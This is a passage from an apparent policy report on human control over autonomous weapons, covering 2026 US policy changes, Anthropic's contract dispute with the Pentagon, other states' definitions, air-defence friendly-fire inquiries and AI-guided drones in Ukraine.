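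In June, opinions differed on what the rewrite would do. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. They wrote that people had already expected an update and that everything depended on its content. Horowitz once directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, so he knows the process but also has a stake in its reputation. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, was more worried. In a letter to Pete Hegseth on 12 June, he asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

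Trump's memorandum gives some support to both. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which resembles a veto. But it orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, without defining which barriers are necessary.

The US military's targeting manual, which it revised in April 2026 without announcing it, gives a better idea of where policy is heading. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the manual describes a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", so people would veto actions rather than approve them. It adds that the speed of future war "may require" completely autonomous systems, but also warns against relying too much on AI. A Pentagon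 official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both could be true, because the manual's chapter concerns the future and the official was describing current practice. But the official's statement would not stop the Pentagon from carrying out the manual's plan later.

Some members of Congress want to put the rules into law before the Pentagon loosens them. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June with support from both parties. The draft would make human judgment and the review process legal requirements. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the weapon keep records of how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon collect reports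 of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. Liang describes the Senate draft's path through Congress as uncertain.

The records would help investigators detect the hollowing out of human control. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to make the greatest possible use of AI and recommended a new command for robotic systems. American legislators from both parties therefore seem to accept restraints on fast weapons as long as the military can still have them.

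### Enough staff to apply the rules?

Rules that require review need people to carry it out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published a report on 14 October 2026 after surveying ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets. Six officials said their teams had found risks in using the project in operations. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor it after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

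The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so these ten can't give a reliable rate, and some of them were at an early stage. The principles also come from a memo, which is not binding in the way a directive is. But a government can weaken a rule without changing its text, by understaffing or underfunding the offices that support it, and the staffing figures are harder to dismiss. In 2023, the division that helps teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three posts and was unlikely to fill the others. Liang reports that the Pentagon also proposed a two-thirds budget cut for its operational testing office, which has to judge whether autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions.

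### Treating delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of systems that shoot down or disable drones. He told officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, anyone who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to the task force that runs the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. One service may not repeat another's safety review unless something important has changed.

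In a corrected version of his counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The corrections changed only which lawyers handle the reviews.

Hegseth's memo deals with the weeks and months before troops get a weapon. It doesn't change the rules for using counter-drone systems in operations, according to the Pentagon press release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. An operator who had to approve each shot in August therefore still has to do so. Delay in getting these systems to troops is a risk, since a base without a working defence can lose people to a cheap drone.

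But officials must do the new paperwork only when they refuse a request. An official who doubts 20 of 100 requests must write 20 signed explanations to refuse them, but none to approve all 100. Public descriptions of the memo mention no matching record of the "risk of action", such as the risk that an approved system will jam an airliner's navigation or hit the wrong aircraft. Some officials will therefore approve systems they would otherwise have sent back for more tests. The collection of failures and near misses that the Senate committee proposed would help correct this.

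Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a date of 7 January 2027 for naming the first commander to Trump and 1 October 2027 for the command to start work. A new command of this kind needs a law from Congress, but according to the November memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

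The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, "while winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that are worth more than the drones. The mission statement doesn't include human judgment, and doesn't have to, because Directive 3000.09 applies to every command. Still, a commander whose job is to field large numbers of drones will have a reason to see each review as an obstacle. A single command could also improve control, for example by giving all drone operators the same training and collecting their accident reports in one place. The command's net effect on human control will depend partly on whether Congress insists on those reports.

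### Can a supplier impose a restraint?

Armed forces buy much of their AI from private companies, so a company could in theory refuse to let its software run an autonomous weapon. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, tried this in 2026. The Pentagon already used Claude on its classified networks, and American forces relied on it in the war with Iran during the resulting dispute.

On 9 January Hegseth required suppliers of AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the designation barred Anthropic from business with a wide range of military contractors, and the Pentagon had six months to remove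 Claude from its systems.

Anthropic's main reason for refusing was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet good enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. According to Hiebert, the company would refuse only until its models could be trusted not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers.

The Pentagon argued that the government, not a company, decides what the military may lawfully do. Trump's June memorandum turns this argument into policy. Commanders answer to elected leaders through the chain of command, and their software has to be available when they need it. Agencies must therefore ensure that no company can disable or substantially alter an AI system without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant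 exceptions for up to a year.

The government has a strong argument against letting a supplier keep an off switch, since no navy could accept a missile defence that might be turned off in the middle of a war. Its argument against limits that both sides can read before they sign is weaker, because a navy that dislikes the limits can buy from someone else. The Pentagon did this the same day by reaching a deal with OpenAI. By designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it also made a similar refusal harder for the next company.

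The OpenAI deal also has a restraint, according to the company. OpenAI's head of national security wrote that its models would run only in the cloud, whereas an autonomous weapon needs software on board. That limits where the models run but not what people use them for. A model in a data centre can still propose a list of targets, and a drone with a good enough connection could act on it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a related argument that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that picks targets, because the drone may only carry out the strike.

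The dispute was still in court in late October 2026. Anthropic had asked all the judges of the federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. A company normally makes that request after losing before a smaller panel, so the Pentagon was probably ahead.

Even if Anthropic wins, one supplier can't keep a military from having a weapon that other suppliers are willing to build. If five companies could do the work and each had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is about 33% (0.8⁵). Suppliers can impose a restraint only if nearly all of them agree on it or one is far ahead of the others. Anthropic had been the only company on the classified networks, but this gave it very little power to hold out once the Pentagon decided to replace it.

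### Definitions in other countries

Other governments publish much less about their rules. Several rely on a definition, which can determine whether the rules cover a weapon at all before anyone asks how much control it needs.

Britain's 2017 military doctrine defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent" and decide on a course of action without human oversight. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that critics had objected to this definition because perhaps no machine could meet it and most other countries used a different one. The doctrine classed Phalanx as "automated" rather than autonomous, although in automatic mode it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. Britain has since withdrawn the doctrine and declined to adopt a new official definition.

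Since 2022 Britain has opposed weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The policy covers design and testing as well as the attack itself. But "involvement" is a weaker requirement than "control", and the policy doesn't specify whether an operator must approve an attack or only be able to veto it. Britain has also declared that it has no armed autonomous aircraft and doesn't intend to develop any. It has ordered the Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition. The manufacturer says its operator must approve each strike, although company officials have claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous mission more or less exists. Watts warned that outsiders generally can't verify the operator's role, so Britain's declaration is hard to check.

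France promised in 2019 not to build "killer robots". In 2021 its defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, set out what this meant. It rejected weapons that could change their own rules for attacking targets and act without their commanders assessing the situation. It accepted weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders set limits on their use and people remain responsible for them. The ban doesn't cover guns that follow fixed rules, so France can keep all its missile defences without breaking its promise. The limits on use restrain France more than the ban does, because they apply to weapons it might actually buy.

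China's 2022 working paper shows most clearly how a ban can leave every existing weapon alone. A weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five of these features:

| Feature | Phalanx on automatic | Munition that hunts vehicles with no radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Can be | Yes |
| No human control during the whole mission | No, the crew switches it on and watches | Arguable, since a person launches it into a chosen area |
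| Impossible to stop | No | Yes, after launch |
| Attacks regardless of target or conditions | No | No, if it looks for certain vehicles |
| Learns and extends its abilities by itself | No | No |

The munition has at most three of the five features, even though its operator can do nothing after launch. A manufacturer could exempt any weapon from the ban by removing one feature, for example by adding a stop button that nobody has time to press or by freezing the software before launch. Banning every weapon with any one of the features would be absurd, because the ban would include rifles, which are lethal. A useful ban would have to cover specific combinations, such as a lethal weapon that nobody can stop and that searches an area where civilians may be.

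China's 2022 paper also describes an acceptable weapon, which stays under human control and can be suspended by people at any time. That would be a demanding rule, because the munition without a radio link would fail it. But the munition wouldn't count as unacceptable either, since it lacks some of the five features. China hasn't explained how it would treat weapons between the two categories, which are the ones armed forces are most likely to want. It also hasn't published a rule that holds its own forces to either category. Hiebert reports that researchers at Georgetown University studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found work on AI that identifies and strikes targets on land, at sea and in space.

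In 2019 Russia defined an autonomous weapon as an unmanned device, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without any involvement of an operator. The exception for ordnance probably excludes loitering munitions, since they are a type of ammunition. Ruling out "any involvement" excludes many more weapons, since somebody has to launch them. In later papers Russia listed ways of keeping control, such as limiting the targets, duration and area of an attack, and being able to switch the weapon off. These are sensible measures, and several also appear in the American directive, but Russia treats them as options and insists on choosing among them itself.

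Israel hasn't published a directive comparable to the American one. In Geneva it has spoken of human judgment rather than human control and has pointed to legal reviews of new weapons. It also has one of the oldest weapons that fit the American definition of autonomy, the Harpy, a munition that looks for enemy radars and dives into them. Israel Aerospace Industries developed it in the 1980s. A strict rule of human approval would therefore make Israel give up a weapon it has had for decades, while a rule that restricted the Harpy to radars would require almost no change.

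### The rules side by side

Britain, France, China and Russia have all joined Additional Protocol I. Its Article 36, from which the British campaign group takes its name, obliges them to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States and Israel haven't joined but conduct legal reviews anyway. Beyond that, their public rules and positions differ:

| | Approval of each engagement? | Veto? | Limits on use? | Review before fielding? | Weapons already in service |
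|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes, for exempt defences | Yes, on time and area | Yes, by senior officials as well as lawyers | Supervised defences skip the senior review |
| Britain | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Legal review | No general exemption, but old doctrine classed Phalanx as "automated" |
| France | No | Not always | Yes, set by commanders | Legal review | Outside the ban if their rules are fixed |
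| China | No public rule | Only in its description of acceptable weapons | No public rule | Treaty duty, practice unknown | Outside the proposed ban |
| Russia | No | Optional | Optional | Treaty duty, practice unknown | Munitions fall outside the definition |
| Israel | No public rule | No public rule | No public rule | Legal review | No public rule |

None of the six governments publicly requires a person to approve each engagement by every weapon. A government that did so would in effect give up autonomous weapons. The United States and France, which have published the most, both rely on limits on use, which still let missile defences work at the speed they need. Both accepted these limits without a treaty or any promise from their rivals, which suggests they don't consider them a serious military disadvantage.

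Rules like these are also easy to undo, so rivals have little reason to count on them. Hegseth can replace Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress.

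## Accident inquiries: air defences that fired on the wrong target

When the Pentagon exempts fast defences from senior review, it relies on an operator to stop a mistaken engagement in time. Air-defence crews have had that job for decades, and some have shot down airliners or aircraft from their own side. Investigators then recorded what the crews could see, how long they had and who could have stopped the shot. The changes the armed forces made afterwards are good evidence of which restraints they will accept, because they had seen the consequences of a mistake.

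### The operator's role in 28 systems

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range guns or missiles such as Phalanx, eleven, such as the American Patriot, protect a wider area, and six shoot down ballistic missiles. They traced how upgrades had automated each system. They also recorded how quickly each system can react in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough measures of how much room is left for human control.

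Many short-range systems reportedly react about six seconds after detecting a target. Russia's much longer-range S-400 needs nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Designers of India's ballistic missile defence have said that it may need a person only to abort an interception. Bode and Watts conclude that upgrades have left operators with a small but extremely hard role. Operators mostly watch the machine and have seconds to notice its rare mistakes, often without knowing how it classifies targets.

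But those six seconds are the machine's reaction time. The operator in the earlier missile example had 11 seconds or more. Some upgrades help the operator. The manufacturer of the Crotale missile system says an infrared camera now lets the crew see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which they can't tell from radar alone.

Bode and Watts relied on manufacturers' brochures, government fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press. Manufacturers may exaggerate what their products can do without an operator. Armed forces keep their rules of engagement secret, and a system that can fire automatically may rarely do so. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of the systems' capabilities than of how much automation crews allow in practice.

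### Can practice set the standard?

Bode and Watts also argue that states came to accept the operator's reduced role without openly deciding to, a point Bode made again in 2025. When diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, they looked mostly at future technology. Bode and Watts, who support a treaty, fear that what air-defence crews already do will undercut any rule the diplomats write.

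Since 1987, American law has barred ballistic missile defences from using lethal force except by "affirmative human decision". Nobody has defined that phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for many years, wrote that the Army could meet the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the console.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took the view in 2020 that a low standard for missile defence can coexist with a high standard for everything else. It wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, shoot at munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposed scale of control, which makes exceptions for such defences, rests on the same idea.

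The reply works as long as the exception doesn't widen. But the 2023 changes to the Pentagon's directive widened its own exemption, which gives some support to Bode and Watts. Showing that negotiators took their standard from missile defence would still require evidence of what they were thinking, which a catalogue of weapons can't provide.

The claim that air defences shoot at munitions rather than people is less reassuring for longer-range systems. Patriot and similar systems are built to shoot at aircraft as well as missiles, and in all the accidents below, the target had people aboard.

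### Iran Air Flight 655

In May 1987 the crew of the American frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi jet for about an hour, and the captain decided not to engage it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The US Navy then gave its captains in the Persian Gulf more freedom to fire first.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire at 10:51, and all 290 people aboard the airliner died.

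The ship's Aegis system, which connects its radars, computers and missiles, tracked the aircraft correctly. It could not tell an airliner from a fighter, so the crew had to judge that themselves. They took the aircraft for an Iranian F-14 and told Rogers that it was descending, although Aegis showed it climbing. They also sent radio warnings and took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility, but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the channels they used.

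Aegis's confusing way of numbering aircraft may explain the mistake about altitude. The system first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then automatically changed this to 4131, the number the frigate USS Sides was using for it. It reassigned 4474 to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Rogers didn't know about the change. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft losing height.

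Rogers could have held his fire, and the officer in charge of air defence could have checked the altitude on his own screen. The captain of the Sides had the same radar data through a data link and did not fire, because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft. His judgement makes it hard to blame the machine alone. But unlike the Sides, the Vincennes was fighting gunboats, and its crew had never used Aegis in combat. The error arose mainly because the crew, under stress, misread correct data from the system.

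Rogers had four minutes, which is a long time by the standards of missile defence. More time would not necessarily have saved the airliner, because he needed someone to tell him that it was climbing.

### Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew. Between the two incidents, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery before it fired.

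In the Tornado case, the Patriot computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew thought it was coming for them. They queried the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which is meant to answer with a coded signal, but got no reply. A 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training had about a minute to decide, and the crew fired.

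British investigators found that the Army had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. They also cited the crew's training, the condition of the Tornado's identification equipment, and the fact that the battery was operating on its own. The crew had no good way to discover the computer's initial error.

Narrower criteria can miss a real missile that flies slightly slower or at a different angle than the designers expected. Still, the Army could have limited the criteria to missiles that Iraq might fire. That limit on use would not have used up any of the one minute the crew had to respond.

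It isn't entirely clear how much control the crews had. According to Bode and Watts, the Army ran Patriot in automatic mode during the war, in which an operator who has set the battery to "ready" against a reported missile can only veto the shot, within a few seconds. But the British investigators described a crew that decided to engage the Tornado and launched the missile, which sounds more like human approval.

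Hawley traces the accidents to the 1991 Gulf War. The Army claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional inquiry later put the share below 9%. Over the next 12 years the Army trusted the automatic mode so much that it gave operators less training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews.

Hawley thinks this was backwards, because automation had made the operators' work harder. They had little to do for long periods, so their attention drifted, but they had to step in at once if the machine failed. To step in, they needed to know how the computer classified targets and what mistakes it tended to make. He and his colleagues argued that people can't be expected to take over well in an emergency if they have nothing reasonable to do while the system works normally.

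The Army already knew that the classification was unreliable, but it kept promising that a software fix would come soon and did not warn the crews. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification equipment had also performed poorly in many exercises, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley concluded that it is unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a system this complex. He was writing about one weapon, but he had worked on it and had seen its crews before and after the accidents.

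### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian Tor-M1 unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off. All 176 people aboard died. The Tor is a vehicle-mounted, short-range missile system that often works without a connection to the wider radar network. The crew could see a radar track but did not have a full picture of civilian air traffic.

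Iranian commanders had put the unit on the highest alert and had told it several times that cruise missiles were on their way. The operator mistook the airliner for one and asked for permission to fire. His message didn't get through, because of either jamming or a busy network, and he had about ten seconds to decide.

Iran's civil aviation authority reported in July 2020 that the crew had moved the air-defence unit and failed to realign its radar. This put its bearings off by 107 degrees, so the airliner seemed to be coming from the wrong direction. The authority added that the operator was not allowed to fire without an answer from command. Canadian government investigators later called Iran's account misleading, though they found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack.

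Nobody has confirmed which mode the system was in. Bode and Watts think it was probably manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software wouldn't have classified it as one. If so, the operator made the final mistake after the faulty set-up had misled him. He also broke an existing rule requiring him to wait. Any rule requiring approval has to cover what happens when the link fails, and a crew that expects to die within seconds may not obey it.

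A Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard. The shootdown resembles the previous case in that the launcher was apparently working alone, without the command vehicle and large search radar that complete a battery. Older versions of the Buk may also have had trouble telling airliners from military aircraft. The launcher came from Russia, which denies involvement, and it isn't known how carefully its crew checked the target.

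### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile struck. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to Air Force Times (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

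The Gettysburg, like the Vincennes, was an Aegis cruiser. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had answered American air strikes that night with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets carried the label "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile.

Several systems that should have corrected the mistake were not working properly. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification equipment had failed several times on the voyage, and the operators on duty didn't know it was faulty that night. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could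 land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

The captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire, so a human approved the attack. Published accounts don't make clear how many seconds he had. Other people could have intervened, at least before the second shot. The carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols where the supposed missile had been, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so anyone trying to prevent the second would have had to act almost immediately.

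The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". They also described the faulty equipment and the crew's lack of practice. Gettysburg had worked with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" from the crew, but doesn't mention the identification equipment.

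Bode and Watts argued in 2021 that explanations of such accidents tend to blame human error instead of scrutinising the automation. The Navy's summary fits that argument, but the Navy also paid to repair the machine after the accident, which does not fit it.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* reports that all six crew members ejected safely and that US Central Command described an "apparent friendly fire incident". Early reports, such as *A kuvaiti légvédelem tévedésből lelőtt három amerikai gépet* (2026) on the Hungarian news site 444, blamed Kuwaiti air defences. The incident looked like a larger repeat of the Patriot accidents.

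A week later the explanation had changed. According to a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in *Drie Amerikaanse F-15’s verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) on the Dutch aviation site Up in the Sky, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had shot down all three jets, possibly after misidentifying them. Investigators were still checking whether ground-based systems had also been involved. If the pilot shot down all three, the losses are not evidence about automated air defence.

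An American F-16 crashed into the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire brought it down, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026). *Iranian missile or friendly fire?*, by Stephen N R, describes conflicting accounts, one of which blames an Iranian missile. As of early December, no published inquiry appears to have established that an automated air defence shot down a friendly aircraft in this war.

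### What the armed forces changed

The three American cases led to these reforms, as far as the public record goes:

| | Firing rules | Training | Displays and identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No change reported | Research on crews and stress | Navy redesigned parts of the Aegis displays |
| Patriot, 2003 | Crews needed Air Force permission for each engagement | Slightly longer, but much the same | Advisers still saw no robust fix for identification in 2005 |
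| Gettysburg, 2024 | No change made public | 15 new initiatives | Over $55 million for faults in Aegis |

After Vincennes, the Navy ran a seven-year research project and removed obvious sources of error from the Aegis displays. After Gettysburg, it found that the identification fault affected many other ships and began to correct the software. Many of the investigators' conclusions remain secret, so the Navy may also have changed its firing rules without saying so publicly. Iran responded publicly to Flight 752 mostly through its courts, which sentenced the commander of the Tor unit to prison in 2023.

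None of these armed forces is known to have given up automatic mode, but that does not necessarily mean they refuse to accept human control. A person decided to fire on the Iranian airliner, the Tornado and the Super Hornets, and probably on the Ukrainian airliner too, so requiring human approval would have changed nothing in those cases. The crews lacked correct information, or a warning that their information was unreliable.

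The only reform known to have slowed a weapon is the new Patriot rule, which required crews to get specific permission from the Air Force's controlling authority before engaging a target. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still needed this permission, and that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a request. The US Army therefore accepted a delay in a defensive weapon during a war and without a treaty, although armed forces are thought to resist this kind of restraint most.

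The circumstances made the delay easier to accept. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the war, against about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or over 4,500 friendly flights per engagement. Waiting for approval tends to be worthwhile when most traffic is harmless. The rule also gave the decision to people who could see more of the sky than a battery crew could, so they had better information.

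Training was harder to reform than the firing rule. The Army could change the rule with an order, but good training takes months of crews' time every year. The Army Research Laboratory planned a series of tests to find out how Patriot crews could keep control of the system, but the Army didn't run them as planned, and they led to no significant changes in training.

Some useful restraints would hardly slow a crew's response. A navy could require crews to switch to stricter firing rules whenever the identification equipment or data link fails, and to tell each new shift about the fault. This would delay firing only while the equipment was broken. But the crew of the Gettysburg could not have followed such a rule, because they didn't know about the fault. The system would first have to detect and display its own failures. Governments could also close the airspace. In 2014, Ukraine left its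 airspace open to airliners at MH17's altitude, although more than ten of its military aircraft had been shot down over the region in the preceding four weeks.

### The losses that never happened

Accident files can't show how often automation has saved a ship, because nobody opens an inquiry when an automatic gun destroys a missile that a person would have noticed too late. That is the figure most needed to judge the danger of requiring human approval. The attack on the Stark shows that waiting can kill people too, but it is a single case.

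The files also omit most cases where people stopped the machine from making a mistake. Gettysburg's crew targeted a third jet but didn't fire, and this became public only because investigators were already looking into the other two. If operators often catch such errors, accident records make them look much worse at their job than they are.

The Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on what one counts. Patriot batteries engaged 11 targets, and two of them were friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that the US Army called unacceptable. Across 41,000 coalition flights, the same two errors come to about one in 20,000, though many of those flights never came near a Patriot. The 18% figure is also very uncertain. If one treats the 11 engagements as independent trials, two errors are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%.

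People also shoot down friendly aircraft with little automation involved. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, and the Kuwaiti pilot may have made a similar mistake in 2026. To find out whether automation makes such errors more or less likely, one would have to compare crews who face the same traffic and the same attacks with their systems in different modes.

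The US Navy probably has some of the data for a rough comparison. By the time of the Gettysburg accident, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times in a little over a year. The Navy could count how many of its interceptions were automatic, how many seconds the crew had in each, and how often an operator stopped a shot. It doesn't appear to have published those numbers.

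## Field reports: drones in Ukraine and AI targeting in Gaza and Iran

Air-defence crews fire quickly because they think something is about to hit them. An armed force that attacks a truck, a building or a man on a list usually picks the moment itself and sets its own pace, for example by deciding how many targets to strike in a day and how many people will check them. The case for leaving out human review is much stronger when the enemy or the target makes speed necessary than when the attacker chooses it.

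No published investigation of the weapons used in current wars is as detailed as the Navy's inquiries into its own shootdowns. Most of the evidence comes from officials, manufacturers and anonymous insiders, who all have reasons to slant their accounts.

### How jamming cuts off the pilot

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive-carrying quadcopter that a pilot steers using live video. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies the drone uses. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the noise gets stronger relative to the pilot's commands as the drone flies away from the pilot and toward a jammer.

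Suppose a pilot sits 10 km from a target that carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals at equal strength. When it is 500 m from the target, it is 9.5 km from the pilot, and the jammer's signal is (9.5/0.5)², or about 360, times as strong as the pilot's. Radios can avoid some of the jamming by hopping between frequencies, but the link still tends to fail on the last stretch, where the pilot most needs it.

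Automatic terminal guidance solves this by steering the drone without a radio link. The pilot marks an object in the video, and the software stores its image, finds it again in each new frame and corrects the course. Russia and Ukraine have both worked on such guidance since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Ukraine did so because it was losing drones when their signal failed short of the target.

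A pilot can keep control of a drone despite jamming if the two are connected by a thin optical cable. Russian and Ukrainian forces both fly such drones, and the pilot can steer or turn away until impact. But the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag. An army that uses guidance software instead gets a lighter drone that can fly further, but the pilot loses the last chance to call off the attack.

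### What the crew decides before the link fails

A New York Times report, reposted as *Ukranian Drones*, describes an attack with the Bumblebee, an American-made quadcopter with AI guidance. A Ukrainian soldier called Bober checked the drone's pictures, then a digital map, and agreed that the crew had found the right building. His colleague Lipa locked on to it and flipped a switch that released the drone from his control. The drone lost its signal on the way down and hit an outside wall. It isn't clear whether the strike hurt anyone.

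Bober and Lipa approved this attack in a meaningful sense. They had the map as a second source of information, time to compare the two sources, and the option not to flip the switch. But once they flipped it, they couldn't call off the attack. At 100 km/h, for example, a drone takes 18 seconds to hit a target it locked onto from 500 m, and 72 seconds from 2 km. Someone could walk up to the building in that time. However, an artillery shell can be in the air for about as long, and its crew can't recall it either.

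Software that infers which target the pilot intended is a harder problem. Mex, a pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade, told Reuters that his guidance system had learned to recognise objects such as motorcycles and cars. If he sets the aim point while the drone is still two or three kilometres from a car, the software moves the aim point onto the car. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that the system helped him hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 km away, which he thought he could not have hit otherwise. But if two vehicles are close together, the software may aim for the wrong one, and he may never find out.

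### How many drones, and how often they hit

AI-guided drones were rare in Ukraine in 2024. The armed forces bought 10,000 that year, about one for every 200 of the roughly two million drones the country produced. Kateryna Bondar, who studies the subject for CSIS, estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it would buy in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). No public count shows whether Ukraine reached that goal.

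By 2026 AI guidance was in wide use. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that Ukrainian forces had more than 70 systems that use AI or computer vision to strike targets. The ministry wants to equip every drone at the front with AI guidance. In September it announced that successful strikes using this guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting figure, so the number of strikes is unclear.

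Estimates of how often the drones hit come from very different kinds of source:

| Drone | Hit rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone without AI guidance, 2024 | 30–50%, as low as 10% for new pilots | Unnamed Ukrainian official, speaking to Reuters |
| FPV drone without AI guidance | 10–20% | CSIS, from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | 70–80% | The same CSIS interviews |
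| Bumblebee | Over 70% | The manufacturer's sales pamphlet |

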